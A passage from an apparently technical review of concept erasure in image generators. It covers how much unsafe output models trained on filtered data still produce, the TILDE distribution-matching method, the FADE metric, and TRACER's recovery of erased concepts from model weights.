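A judge's false alarms could also create a floor, and the 1% rate under harmless prompts probably understates them, since a picture of a kitchen is easier to clear than one of a man lying in a red puddle. The accuracy and recall that Helff and colleagues report imply that LlavaGuard wrongly flagged about 9.7% of the safe images in their test, which includes borderline cases. If that held for the adversarial prompts, the true rate $t$ behind the measured 18.3% would satisfy

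$$0.183 = 0.914\,t + 0.097\,(1-t),$$

which gives about 10.5%. The estimate is rough, because the test images are mostly real and these are generated, but it is quite possible that a large part of the floor is error.

The other judges' unsafe rates for the filtered model were 9.2%, 9.2% and 19.3%. All are above zero, but they differ by as much as a factor of two, so the true rate remains uncertain. One of these judges, Meta's LlamaGuard-3, flagged 12.8% of the training images but only 9.2% of the filtered model's images, most of which came from adversarial prompts. It had missed nearly all the unsafe images in the test by Helff and colleagues. Its verdicts seem to depend heavily on the setup.

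Results from half-trained models also suggest that some flags are errors. After 25,000 steps, LlavaGuard flagged 33.5% of the filtered model's pictures and 33.7% of the unfiltered model's. By 100,000 steps the rates had fallen to 15.6% and 20.0%. Filtering made almost no difference at the early stage, so unsafe training images can't explain the higher rates at that point. LlavaGuard probably misclassifies distorted bodies as injuries or nudity. Friedrich and colleagues saw something similar when overlong fine-tuning degraded one model's pictures into artefacts that the judge flagged.

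If malformed pictures explained most of the filtered model's final rate of flagged pictures, a larger network should have lowered that rate, assuming it draws more cleanly. Friedrich and colleagues trained a model three times the size, with 3.6 billion parameters, and its rates were almost the same as the smaller model's, at 16.3% with filtered data and 19.7% with unfiltered data. With little effort, people could check a few hundred of the filtered model's flagged pictures to find out how many are really unsafe.

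### Real photographs

To test whether synthetic training images caused the unsafe outputs, Friedrich and colleagues drew 1.5 million real images from MONET, a large web collection, filtered them with LlavaGuard and trained the same model on them. The rate of unsafe images rose to 23.1%, so synthetic training images do not explain the floor.

It is unclear why the rate rose. The photographs differ from the synthetic images in their subjects, their captions and probably in how many ordinary people they show. The result also comes from a single run, and without a model trained on the unfiltered photographs, nobody can tell how much the filter helped. Still, most of the generators used in concept erasure research were trained on web images, so for them 23.1% may be a better guide than 16.6%.

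### What the text encoder contributes

In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues traced the floor to "the text encoder's own pretraining". The image model had seen no unsafe images, but its text encoder, T5-Gemma, had learned from web data what the words in an unsafe prompt mean. They tested this by training the image model with three frozen text encoders, and the table gives the share of unsafe outputs for each.

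| Text encoder | Filtered data (%) | Unfiltered data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6 | 20.6 |
| CLIP | 14.7 | 18.5 |
| Safe-CLIP | 9.6 | 13.0 |

Safe-CLIP is a version of CLIP edited to ignore unsafe content. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, fine-tuned a language model to rewrite harmless captions as unsafe ones and generated matching images, which gave them 165,000 sets of safe and unsafe captions and images. They then trained the encoder $\mathcal{T}$ so that, for an unsafe caption $t^*$ and its harmless counterpart $t$,

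$$\mathcal{T}(t^*) \approx \mathcal{T}_0(t) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{T}(t) \approx \mathcal{T}_0(t),$$

where $\mathcal{T}_0$ is the original encoder. An unsafe prompt gets roughly the vectors of its harmless version, and a harmless prompt keeps the vectors it had.

The fairest comparison is with CLIP, because Safe-CLIP is an edited version of it. On filtered data, the rate was 16.6% with T5-Gemma, 14.7% with CLIP and 9.6% with Safe-CLIP, so the edit lowered it by 5.1 points. But this doesn't show that the encoder is the source of the floor. Safe-CLIP turns a request for a bloody street fight into something closer to a request for people in a street, which would reduce unsafe images wherever the knowledge needed to draw them is stored.

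For the revised version, Friedrich and colleagues looked for the leak directly. They averaged the encoder's vectors for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, and took the difference as an "unsafe direction". With $u$ as the unit vector in that direction, they replaced each vector $e$ in a prompt by

$$e' = e - (e\cdot u)\,u$$

and generated pictures from 256 prompts with 16 different starting noises each. The filtered model's rate was 15.6% before the change and 16.8% after it. Removing a random direction instead gave 15.4%. Each figure has a margin of about 1.1 points, so removing the unsafe direction did not help.

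This rules out a single removable direction in the encoder as the cause of the floor. It is weak evidence about information spread over many directions, which seems more likely, since requests for nudity and for a massacre have little in common beyond being unsafe. The revised paper no longer attributes the floor to the encoder's pretraining and points to the image model instead, though it still recommends Safe-CLIP to lower the rate.

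Another possible approach is to filter the encoder's own training data. Poppi and colleagues compared ordinary CLIP, their edited version, Safe-CLIP, and a CLIP model trained on DataComp, a dataset cleaned of explicit content. They gave each encoder unsafe captions and had it pick the best match from a pool of mostly harmless images. With nude pictures in the pool, ordinary CLIP picked an unsafe image 57.1% of the time, the DataComp model 55.6% and Safe-CLIP 8.4%. With a more varied set of disturbing images, the figures were 47.8%, 64.0% and 16.7%. The DataComp model isn't a matched reference for CLIP, because the two learned from different collections. Even so, cleaning the training data made little difference to how often the encoder picked unsafe images, while editing CLIP after training greatly reduced it.

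### Composition, by elimination

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the floor probably comes from the image model's ability to assemble unsafe pictures from individually safe parts. They infer this because the other explanations failed. To test it directly, they would have to remove the suspected parts, such as bare skin or red liquids, from the training data and train again.

The results by prompt are compatible with composition. In the test with 16 starting noises, 57% of the prompts never gave an unsafe picture, 40% did so sometimes and 2% did so every time. If every prompt had had the same 15.6% chance, about 93% of them would have given at least one unsafe picture in 16 attempts:

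$$1-(1-0.156)^{16} \approx 0.93 .$$

Unsafe images therefore cluster around certain prompts. The model may easily satisfy some prompts by combining safe things it saw in training, while others depend on things it has never seen. But a judge that labels certain themes unsafe would produce the same clustering.

### Categories that respond to filtering

The effect of filtering varies by category of unsafe image. The next table gives each category's share of the 96,000 unsafe training images, and the percentage of all outputs the judge put in that category for models trained on the cleanest and the most contaminated data.

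| Category | Share of unsafe training images (%) | Outputs at 0% unsafe data (%) | Outputs at 9.6% unsafe data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5 | 2.92 | 3.68 |
| Nudity | 27.9 | 2.71 | 5.07 |
| Violence | 14.3 | 4.98 | 7.11 |
| Sexual content | 13.7 | 2.39 | 3.88 |
| Hate | 3.2 | 0.57 | 1.21 |
| Self-harm | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The overall rate rises by 9.8 points, and nudity, violence and sexual content account for 6.0 of them. Weapons and drugs make up the largest part of the unsafe training images, but adding them changes little.

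The labelling rule plausibly explains this. LlavaGuard's policy permits many pictures of weapons. When Helff and colleagues ran it on ImageNet, it put 36,000 images in the weapons and drugs category but rated only 11,000 of them unsafe. Filtering by that rule would leave about 25,000 of these images in the data, many of them showing rifles and tanks. By contrast, the judge rated about 90% of the nude pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 as violations. A filter that follows the policy therefore probably removes most nudity but leaves many pictures from which a model can learn what a gun looks like.

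For hate and self-harm, Friedrich and colleagues found no significant link between the training data and the output. They attribute this to these categories depending more on a scene's meaning than on its appearance. However, the evidence is thin, because a rate of 0.23% is only 23 pictures in 10,000, and the training data contained only about 190 distinct self-harm images, each repeated hundreds of times in the contaminated mixtures.

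The floor varies even more between kinds of prompt. In a random sample of 4,000 prompts, about 400 per category, the filtered model produced an unsafe image for 154 of the nudity prompts (roughly 38%), about 32% of the violence prompts and about 16% of the weapons prompts. Anyone who tests an eraser on nudity prompts like these should therefore expect a floor more than twice the average.

### Different training runs

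The share of unsafe images from filtered models also depends on chance. Friedrich and colleagues trained the filtered and unfiltered models five times each with different random seeds, then generated images from each model with five seeds. The unfiltered models averaged between 21.6% and 22.0% unsafe images. The filtered ones ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, with a mean of 17.7%.

The reported 95% confidence interval for the filtered models is 16.7% to 18.8%, but this treats 25 measurements as independent when there are only five trained models. Calculating it from the five models' averages gives a wider interval of roughly 15% to 20%. In the published figures for both kinds of model, the five results for the first training seed also match the five results for the first generation seed exactly and in the same order. This is very unlikely to be chance, so some of the numbers were probably copied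 by mistake.

The main finding holds despite these problems, because the highest of the 25 rates for filtered models, 20.1%, is below the lowest for unfiltered models, 20.6%. In a separate check with two seeds, Friedrich and colleagues tested the models every 12,500 steps. From 50,000 steps on, more contaminated data always meant more unsafe pictures. Smaller differences are less certain, and the three-point gain from the four-judge filter is well within the spread between training seeds.

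Filtering out 1.2% of the images did not noticeably reduce quality. FID was 28.1 for the filtered model and 27.9 for the unfiltered one, and the scores for caption matching and human preference barely changed. This is unsurprising with so few images removed. As in the child-filtering study, such scores can also miss the loss of particular subjects.

### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

Developers usually fine-tune a generator after its main training to make its pictures more attractive. Friedrich and colleagues did this to all seven models with Alchemist, a set of 3,350 captioned images that Startsev and Ustyuzhanin (2025) selected to raise aesthetic quality. All four judges rated every image in the set safe.

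The rate of unsafe images rose for every model. It went from 16.6% to 25.3% for the filtered model and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the model trained on the original data. The benefit of filtering the original data thus shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3, which is less than the variation between training seeds. The gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated model fell from 9.8 points to 6.9.

The fine-tuning was unusually heavy, with 20,000 steps on about 3,100 usable images, so each model was trained on every image more than 1,600 times. But the rates also rose with only 1,000 steps, by 8.7 points for the filtered model and 9.4 points for the filtered model with Safe-CLIP. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the models simply became better at drawing realistic pictures, including the unsafe ones described in the prompts.

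*SPQR* (2025), a benchmark of how well erasure survives harmless fine-tuning, shows models treated with ESD, AdvUnlearn, STEREO and RECE producing harmful or explicit pictures afterwards. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports that an edit to FLUX cut the number of unsafe pictures in a small test from 11 to 3, and that fine-tuning brought it back to 7. Fine-tuning also makes a model trained only on filtered, safe images produce more unsafe pictures, so some increase is expected even when an edited model has retained nothing. Only the increase beyond the filtered model's is evidence of retained knowledge.

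That caution applies to broad categories such as "unsafe", which a model can partly assemble from permitted training material. It does not weaken the earlier results on celebrities' faces or on the language models in *Deep Ignorance*.

### Scoring an eraser against zero or against the floor

Suppose someone applies three erasers to the model trained on the original data and tests them with the same 10,000 prompts. The rates below are invented, except for the original model's 20.6% and the filtered model's 16.6%, which are real. The last column uses the share of the gap closed, as in the ImageNet comparison.

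| Eraser (invented) | Unsafe outputs (%) | Reduction from the full model (%) | Share of gap to filtered model closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18.6 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 16.6 | 19 | 100 |
| C | 10.0 | 51 | 265 |

If the target is zero unsafe images, A and B look like failures, and C gets halfway. If the target is the filtered model's rate, A gets halfway, B matches a model that never trained on unsafe images, and C falls well below that rate. The first target suits suppression, and the second suits removal.

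The last column is unreliable because the gap is small and the floor varies between training runs. The unfiltered models averaged 21.8% over the five seeds. Eraser A closes 44% of the gap if the floor is the lowest of the five filtered averages, and 128% if it is the highest. A fair comparison would need several filtered models and should report differences in percentage points, along with their spread.

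Friedrich and colleagues did not test an eraser, so it is unknown whether one would fall below the floor on these prompts. Two results suggest that it could. The generator with the edited Safe-CLIP encoder and unfiltered data scored 13.0%, below the 14.7% of the generator with ordinary CLIP and filtered data. The Safe-CLIP generator was trained from scratch with the edited encoder in place, so this isn't quite a test of erasure. Poppi and colleagues put Safe-CLIP into an existing model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the rate of unsafe pictures on the I2P prompts fell from 35.7% to 22.2%, but they had no filtered version of that model to compare it with.

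The company Black Forest Labs (2026) says that its measures after training reduce vulnerabilities by 77 to 98% before release. In Friedrich and colleagues' main comparison, filtering lowered the rate by 19%. The two figures aren't comparable because the company's is self-reported and concerns more serious risks than the nine categories do.

Adversarial prompts may be harder for erasers to handle than these results suggest, because they often avoid the names that erasers act on, and an eraser would have to cover nine categories at once. Friedrich and colleagues have released their trained models to researchers, who could erase the unsafe categories from the unfiltered model and compare the result with the filtered one without training a new model.

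## Matching the distribution a filtered model would have

An edited model may produce unwanted pictures at the same rate as a filtered model and still generate quite different pictures the rest of the time. Most erasure methods don't control those other pictures, because their training objectives specify a change to the model rather than the result it should reach. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) takes a model trained without the concept as the ideal and works out which distribution of pictures an edited model should have to come close to it.

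### The closest distribution without the concept

Let $p_{\text{pre}}(x\mid y)$ be the probability that the original model draws picture $x$ for prompt $y$. A forget energy $E(x)\ge 0$ measures how strongly a picture shows the concept, and harmless pictures should have an energy of zero. George and colleagues look for the distribution $p$ that solves

$$\min_p\ \mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot\mid y)\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}(\cdot\mid y))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y,\,x\sim p}[E(x)]\le\delta .$$

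The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, is zero when two distributions agree and grows as $p$ gives more probability to images that are rare under $q$. By this measure, the edited model should stay as close as possible to the original on each prompt while keeping the concept's average presence within the limit $\delta$.

Adding the constraint with a multiplier $\beta$ and setting the derivative to zero for each picture gives $\log(p/p_{\text{pre}})=-\beta E(x)$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Hence

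$$p^*(x\mid y)=\frac{p_{\text{pre}}(x\mid y)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z(y)},$$

where $Z(y)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. Two pictures with zero energy keep their original odds, so the probability taken from the concept goes to the harmless pictures in proportion to what they already had.

The link to filtering appears when the energy is a yes-or-no label, 1 if the picture shows the concept and 0 if it does not. Let $q(y)$ be the share of the original model's pictures for prompt $y$ that show it. Then $Z(y)=1-q(y)+q(y)e^{-\beta}$, and as $\beta$ grows the tilt approaches

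$$p^*(x\mid y)=\begin{cases}p_{\text{pre}}(x\mid y)/(1-q(y)) & \text{if } x \text{ does not show the concept,}\\ 0 & \text{if it does.}\end{cases}$$

The target is the original distribution conditioned on the concept's absence. Filtering does the same to the training data, since it deletes the marked images and leaves the relative frequencies of the others unchanged. If a network reproduced its captioned data perfectly, filtering before training would give the same model as tilting the trained model's distribution afterwards. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version from Bayes' rule, $p_r(z)\propto p(z)\,P(\text{kept}\mid z)$, which also covers a labeller that removes only some images of a given kind.

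Suppose the original model, given the prompt "a pet in a park", draws a dog 50% of the time, a cat 30% and a rabbit 20%. The table compares three ways of removing the dogs.

| Result for "a pet in a park" | Dog | Cat | Rabbit | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Conditioned on no dog | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| Dogs mapped to cats | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.78 |
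| Cats only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |

An anchor method, such as Kumari and colleagues', would map dogs to cats. *EraseFlow* (2025) also belongs here, because it gives the target prompt the original model's distribution of pictures for an anchor prompt. The last row is the extreme outcome of training a model to maximise a reward for dogless pictures, since the model can do this by always drawing the same safe animal. All three results are free of dogs, so a dog detector would score them the same, but only the first has the proportions that filtered data would have.

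*Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025) defines success more loosely. The new distribution must be at least $\alpha$ away from the distribution to forget and within $\varepsilon$ of the one to keep. If the distribution to keep is the 0.6 and 0.4 in the conditioned row, the mapped version is about 0.10 away from it, so whether the mapping passes depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$.

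The conditioned distribution also keeps the full model's image quality, whereas a real filtered model has fewer images to learn from and, as in the ImageNet experiments, may draw everything else less well. A model that matched the conditioned distribution exactly would therefore differ from an actual filtered model, usually by producing better images.

### Scoring pictures with CLIP

Nobody has a perfect yes-or-no rule for images, so George and colleagues build the energy from CLIP. For each concept they write a few short descriptions, such as "a photo of Pikachu", and take the average similarity $s(x)$ between the picture and these descriptions. The energy is

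$$E(x)=\begin{cases}0 & s(x)\le\tau,\\ \lambda\,\big(e^{\alpha(s(x)-\tau)}-1\big) & s(x)>\tau,\end{cases}$$

with the multiplier $\beta$ absorbed into $\lambda$. They use $\alpha=10$ and a threshold $\tau$ of 0.20 for styles, 0.21 for objects and 0.22 for characters. For $\lambda$ they try values from 0.5 to 5 and take the smallest that forgets reliably.

The threshold provides most of the protection for other concepts. When George and colleagues erased Pikachu without it, the model forgot the character completely, but the share of correct pictures of related characters fell to 8%. They recommend setting $\tau$ at the 90th to 95th percentile of scores for harmless pictures, so 5 to 10% of harmless pictures are still penalized, though mostly only slightly.

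This energy is much softer than a yes-or-no label. A picture of Pikachu that scores 0.30 keeps a relative weight of $e^{-E}\approx 0.29$ if $\lambda=1$ and about 0.002 if $\lambda=5$. Even a weight of 0.002 may be too large when almost every picture shows him. If 99% of the original model's pictures for a prompt score 0.30 and the rest have zero energy, Pikachu still appears in about 18% of the tilted target's pictures at $\lambda=5$. If those pictures score 0.32 instead, the share is under 2%. Small differences in CLIP similarity therefore determine whether the target resembles a filtered model's distribution.

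Block and colleagues prove that a tilt relying on a learned classifier can reproduce the kept data well and still leak the removed data, because a small classifier error matters a lot where the original model has a sharp peak of probability. To reduce this leakage, they first flatten the original distribution, using $p^{1/T}$ with $T\ge 1$, and then apply the classifier. They tested this only on language models, but a named character in an image generator is probably this kind of peak.

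### Training the correction

The tilt reweights finished pictures, whereas a diffusion model works one denoising step at a time. George and colleagues spread the reweighting over the steps with a function $F_t(z_t,y)$, which is large when a half-finished latent $z_t$ is likely to end as a harmless picture. Each step of the edited model, $P_\theta$, should differ from the original step only by

$$\frac{P_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)}{P_{\text{pre}}(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,y)}=\frac{F_{t-1}(z_{t-1},y)}{F_t(z_t,y)} .$$

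Multiplying over all steps cancels the middle terms and leaves $F_0/F_T$. If $F_0$ is proportional to $e^{-E}$ and $F_T$ is the same for all starting noise, the finished pictures follow the tilted distribution. The idea comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to sample objects in proportion to a score, whereas ordinary reward training searches for the highest-scoring ones.

Since $F_t$ is unknown, the method learns only its gradient. At each step it estimates the finished picture from the current latent, computes which way to move the latent to lower the energy, and adds the output of a small auxiliary network that corrects for the crude estimate. It then trains a LoRA adapter so that the difference between the edited and original denoising steps matches the resulting direction. When the estimated picture is below the threshold, the energy has no effect and the edited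 model should copy the original. Training needs no images but takes three to five hours per concept on one GPU, far longer than Kumari and colleagues' method.

George and colleagues prove that if a model exactly satisfies the ratio condition, it has the tilted distribution. They add that training matches only gradients, so even a perfect training score would not guarantee that distribution.

The training prompts create a wider gap between theory and practice. The derivation averages over every kind of prompt, but the main training runs use a few dozen prompts written to make the concept clearly visible, such as "pikachu in a forest". "A pet in a park", where the conditioned distribution is easiest to justify, is not that sort of prompt. George and colleagues could have measured directly whether the edited model keeps cats and rabbits in the ratio of three to two, but they report no such count.

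### How well TILDE erases

TILDE was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 against ten other erasers. The test used eight pictures for each of 20 prompts per concept, and a vision-language model answered yes-or-no questions about them. In the table, "forgotten" is the percentage of pictures without the erased concept, and "neighbours" is the percentage of pictures of related concepts, such as Squirtle after erasing Pikachu, that are correct. The last column measures distance from a retrained model, where lower is better.

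| Method | Objects forgotten | Object neighbours | Characters forgotten | Character neighbours | Styles forgotten | Style neighbours | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 77 | 58 | 98 | 23 | 70 | 71 | 200 |
| UCE | 62 | 87 | 92 | 57 | 29 | 93 | 138 |
| Kumari and colleagues' ablation | 61 | 91 | 97 | 59 | 86 | 72 | 152 |
| SHS | 84 | 30 | 85 | 34 | 80 | 17 | 150 |
| EraseFlow | 82 | 53 | 99 | 16 | 86 | 52 | 400 |
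| TILDE | 97 | 72 | 99 | 64 | 88 | 76 | 130 |

TILDE forgot objects more reliably than any of the other ten erasers. Two that the table leaves out came close. Meta-Unlearning reached 95% but kept only 36% of the neighbours, and the preference-based method DUO reached 91% and kept 76%. On characters, only EraseDiff kept more of the neighbours than TILDE (78%), but it forgot the character in just 52% of pictures. Ablation kept far more object neighbours than TILDE (91%) but left the object in 39% of pictures. The conditioned distribution would leave the neighbours almost untouched, and the original model scores 89% on them on average. TILDE's 72% for objects, and 59% for the neighbours of "dog", therefore show that training missed its target close to the concept. George and colleagues attribute this to weights that related concepts share. The energy may also contribute, since a picture of a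 wolf could easily score above 0.21 for "dog". For Pikachu, adding prompts for related characters to the training raised the neighbours' score from 76% to 84% without weakening the erasure.

One experiment compares matching a distribution with maximising a reward. With the same energy and the same kind of adapter, ordinary reward maximisation erased Pikachu in 98% of pictures, but only 33% of its pictures for unrelated prompts were correct, compared with 88% for TILDE. This fits the "cats only" row of the toy example.

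### The comparison with a retrained model

The measure in the last column, FADE, comes from Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*. It adds up the divergence between the erased and the retrained model in both directions:

$$\text{FADE}=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{retrained}}\,\|\,p_{\text{erased}})+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{erased}}\,\|\,p_{\text{retrained}}) .$$

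In the toy example, the distance between the conditioned and the mapped distribution is about 0.20. Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for an image generator, so Cho and colleagues approximate them by having each model generate pictures and comparing how well the two models predict the noise added to those pictures.

TILDE has the lowest score, but the reference behind it is weaker than George and colleagues suggest. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of synthetic pictures in many artistic styles, and used the result as the starting point for erasure. For the reference, they fine-tuned another copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same pictures minus one style, and repeated this for Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet. The reference is not a filtered model by the standard of training from scratch, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 had already been trained on web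 data that included a great deal of art, almost certainly including Van Gogh's. Leaving out the benchmark's "Van Gogh" pictures does not undo that training, and George and colleagues themselves observe that these pictures differ from the real paintings in colour, brushwork and composition.

The scores are also hard to interpret because methods with very different failures score alike. UCE removed the styles from only 29% of pictures and still came within eight points of TILDE, while SHS badly damaged the neighbouring styles and scored 150. These three methods should not have such similar scores if FADE closely tracks either forgetting or preservation. FADE does identify the worst failures, such as MACE, which scored 67,370 after losing nearly all ability to draw other styles. George and colleagues give no score for the model before erasure or for two references trained with different random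 seeds, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the 130 is ordinary variation between training runs.

Cho and colleagues made the first of those comparisons for earlier erasure methods and found that many left the model further from the retrained model than it was before erasure.

### Prompts that ask for the missing concept

With dogs excluded, the original model can still draw other animals for "a pet in a park", but it has nothing suitable to draw for "a dog". If every picture for a prompt shows the concept, then $q(y)=1$ and the conditioned distribution is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. In practice the share is a little below 1, so the distribution is defined but hardly useful as a target. Suppose one picture in a thousand for "a dog" has no dog in it, because the model drew an empty lawn or a shapeless brown smear. Conditioning on the absence of dogs keeps only those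 pictures, so the target for "a dog" consists of the original model's mistakes.

The tilt also has trouble reaching such a target. George and colleagues' constraint applies to an average over prompts, and they use a single $\beta$ for all of them. Their proof assumes that some distribution over pictures the original model could already draw satisfies the constraint. With a yes-or-no energy and $\beta=5$, the share of pictures with dogs for the prompt "a pet in a park" falls from 50% to 0.7%. For a prompt that gives a dog 99% of the time, the same $\beta$ leaves dogs in 40% of the pictures.

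If a filter removes every image captioned "a dog", the training error contains no term for that caption, so the filtered model could draw anything in response without changing its error. The data alone don't determine the output, which also depends on the text encoder, the network's design, the starting weights and whatever the model learned from similar captions. A filtered model still produces an image, as the retrained CIFAR-10 model did when it drew clean pictures of something else for the airplane label, but you have to train the model to find out what it will draw.

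Cho and colleagues offer some evidence that what a filtered model draws in place of a missing concept is at least stable. When they asked models trained without Van Gogh's style for pictures in that style, the models consistently used a different one, with a lot of brown and blue and wavy background patterns, and it was the same across training seeds. ESD, by contrast, scored 100% on a style classifier but drew pictures that varied in style or had none. A stable substitute gives an erasure method a definite target. The result is less general than it looks if these models all began from one pretrained generator, as George and colleagues' references did, because they would then share most of what determines the substitute.

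Many prompts combine the erased concept with others that remain in the filtered data. For "a dog on a skateboard", the data would include skateboards but no dogs, so a filtered model would probably draw a skateboard with something else on it. TILDE may lose more than the dog. After it erased dogs, the CLIP score between pictures and dog prompts was 21.8, against 25.3 for Meta-Unlearning, which erased dogs almost as thoroughly. The missing dog explains some of the drop from the original model's usual 32.6, but the gap between the two methods suggests that TILDE also damaged the rest of the scene.

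An anchor is a replacement concept that someone chooses for the target. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, put the target and its anchor in the same context, so that "Barack Obama waving" becomes "a man waving" and the gesture is kept. George and colleagues object that anchors are arbitrary and can be biased. If the erased concept is dogs, this is a good objection for the prompt "a pet in a park", where the original model's proportions of other pets supply a better answer. For "a dog", something has to replace the dog, and relying on the rare images where the original model fails to draw one is hardly less arbitrary than choosing a cat. Tests of erasure mostly use prompts like "a dog", which name the concept.

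### Telling an erased model from a filtered one

A stricter test drops the search for the concept altogether. A tester receives pictures from either the erased or the filtered model, for any prompt the tester likes, and has to guess which model made them. With one picture, and both models equally likely, the best possible success rate is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. For the conditioned and the mapped pets it is 0.2, so the tester is right 60% of the time. With 100 pictures the tester expects about 60 cats from one model and about 80 from the other, and will rarely be wrong. Small differences become visible to anyone who asks often enough.

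Even filtered models can't be expected to match one another perfectly. Friedrich and colleagues' filtered generators drew unsafe pictures at different rates when only the random seed had changed, so a tester with enough samples could tell them apart. It is sensible to require only that an erased model differ from filtered models no more than they differ from one another. Checking this means training several filtered models as references, except in toy problems where the correct distribution is known exactly. Khalafi and colleagues, for example, erase one component from a mixture of three bell curves and plot how far each method's result is from the distribution that should remain.

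Pictures are also the weakest evidence a tester could have. When a developer publishes the weights, a tester can examine those instead.

### Reading the erased concept from the weights

*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's weights reveal about which concepts its publisher erased, and how many. The attacker has the public base model, the edited model and a long list of words. This matters when the erased concepts are sensitive, for instance if a developer has quietly removed a few private individuals at their request.

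Their method, TRACER, subtracts the base weights from the edited ones. With an eraser such as UCE, the change is large along the erased name's text vector and small elsewhere. For each altered matrix TRACER computes $\Delta W^\top \Delta W$, which records how strongly the edit acts on each input direction, and combines these into a footprint $G$. A set of candidate words $S$ then scores by how much of the footprint its vectors account for:

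$$\phi(S)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(P_S\,G\,P_S)}{\mathrm{tr}(G)},$$

where $P_S$ projects onto the space that the words' vectors span. Before scoring, the method removes directions common to the whole vocabulary, which would otherwise favour the same few words every time. It picks the word that explains most, then the word that explains most of what remains, and stops at a sharp drop in how far the best remaining word stands out from the others. It generates no pictures.

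In tests with twelve erasers on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a vocabulary of 1,000 ImageNet class names, TRACER recovered the exact set of erased objects in every model, except with ESD erasing five objects and ConceptPrune erasing ten, where the rate was 94%. It did about as well on painters' styles and on newer generators. Deng and colleagues also tried the obvious alternative of generating images of every candidate with both models and checking which concepts were missing. Even with the number of erased concepts given, this method found 82% of the concepts that ESD erased singly and 16.2% of those it erased five at a time, while TRACER found 100% in both cases.

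Deng and colleagues tested only erasures that worked reasonably well. They left out cases where an eraser handled too many concepts at once, and they left out faces because the methods they tried damaged other content. They also assume the erased concept is in the vocabulary, although an extension can build phrases from single words.

Identifying which concept was erased from a model is different from recovering that concept. An edit that destroyed a model's ability to draw churches could leave as clear a trace as one that only redirected the word "church". The erased concept can also be identifiable even if every picture the model produces matches a filtered model's. Deng and colleagues did not test TILDE, but they identified every set of concepts erased with EraseFlow, the most similar method, and TILDE's adapter also changes the attention layers that process the prompt.

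The TRACER experiments included no filtered or retrained control, and no edited model from which nothing had been erased. TRACER's stopping rule always returns at least one concept, so it would report one even for a model that had only been fine-tuned on holiday photographs. Measuring the false-alarm rate on such models would show how far to trust it. A filtered model is harder to use as a control because it is trained separately and differs from the full model in every weight. With a matched pair like Creţu and colleagues', one could subtract one model's weights from the other's and run TRACER on the difference. If it returned the filtered concept, part of the footprint would come from the concept's absence and not from the erasure method. An attacker would seldom have such a pair, because developers who release a filtered model usually haven't published the full version, and would have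 to prompt the model for one thing after another to find what it can't draw.
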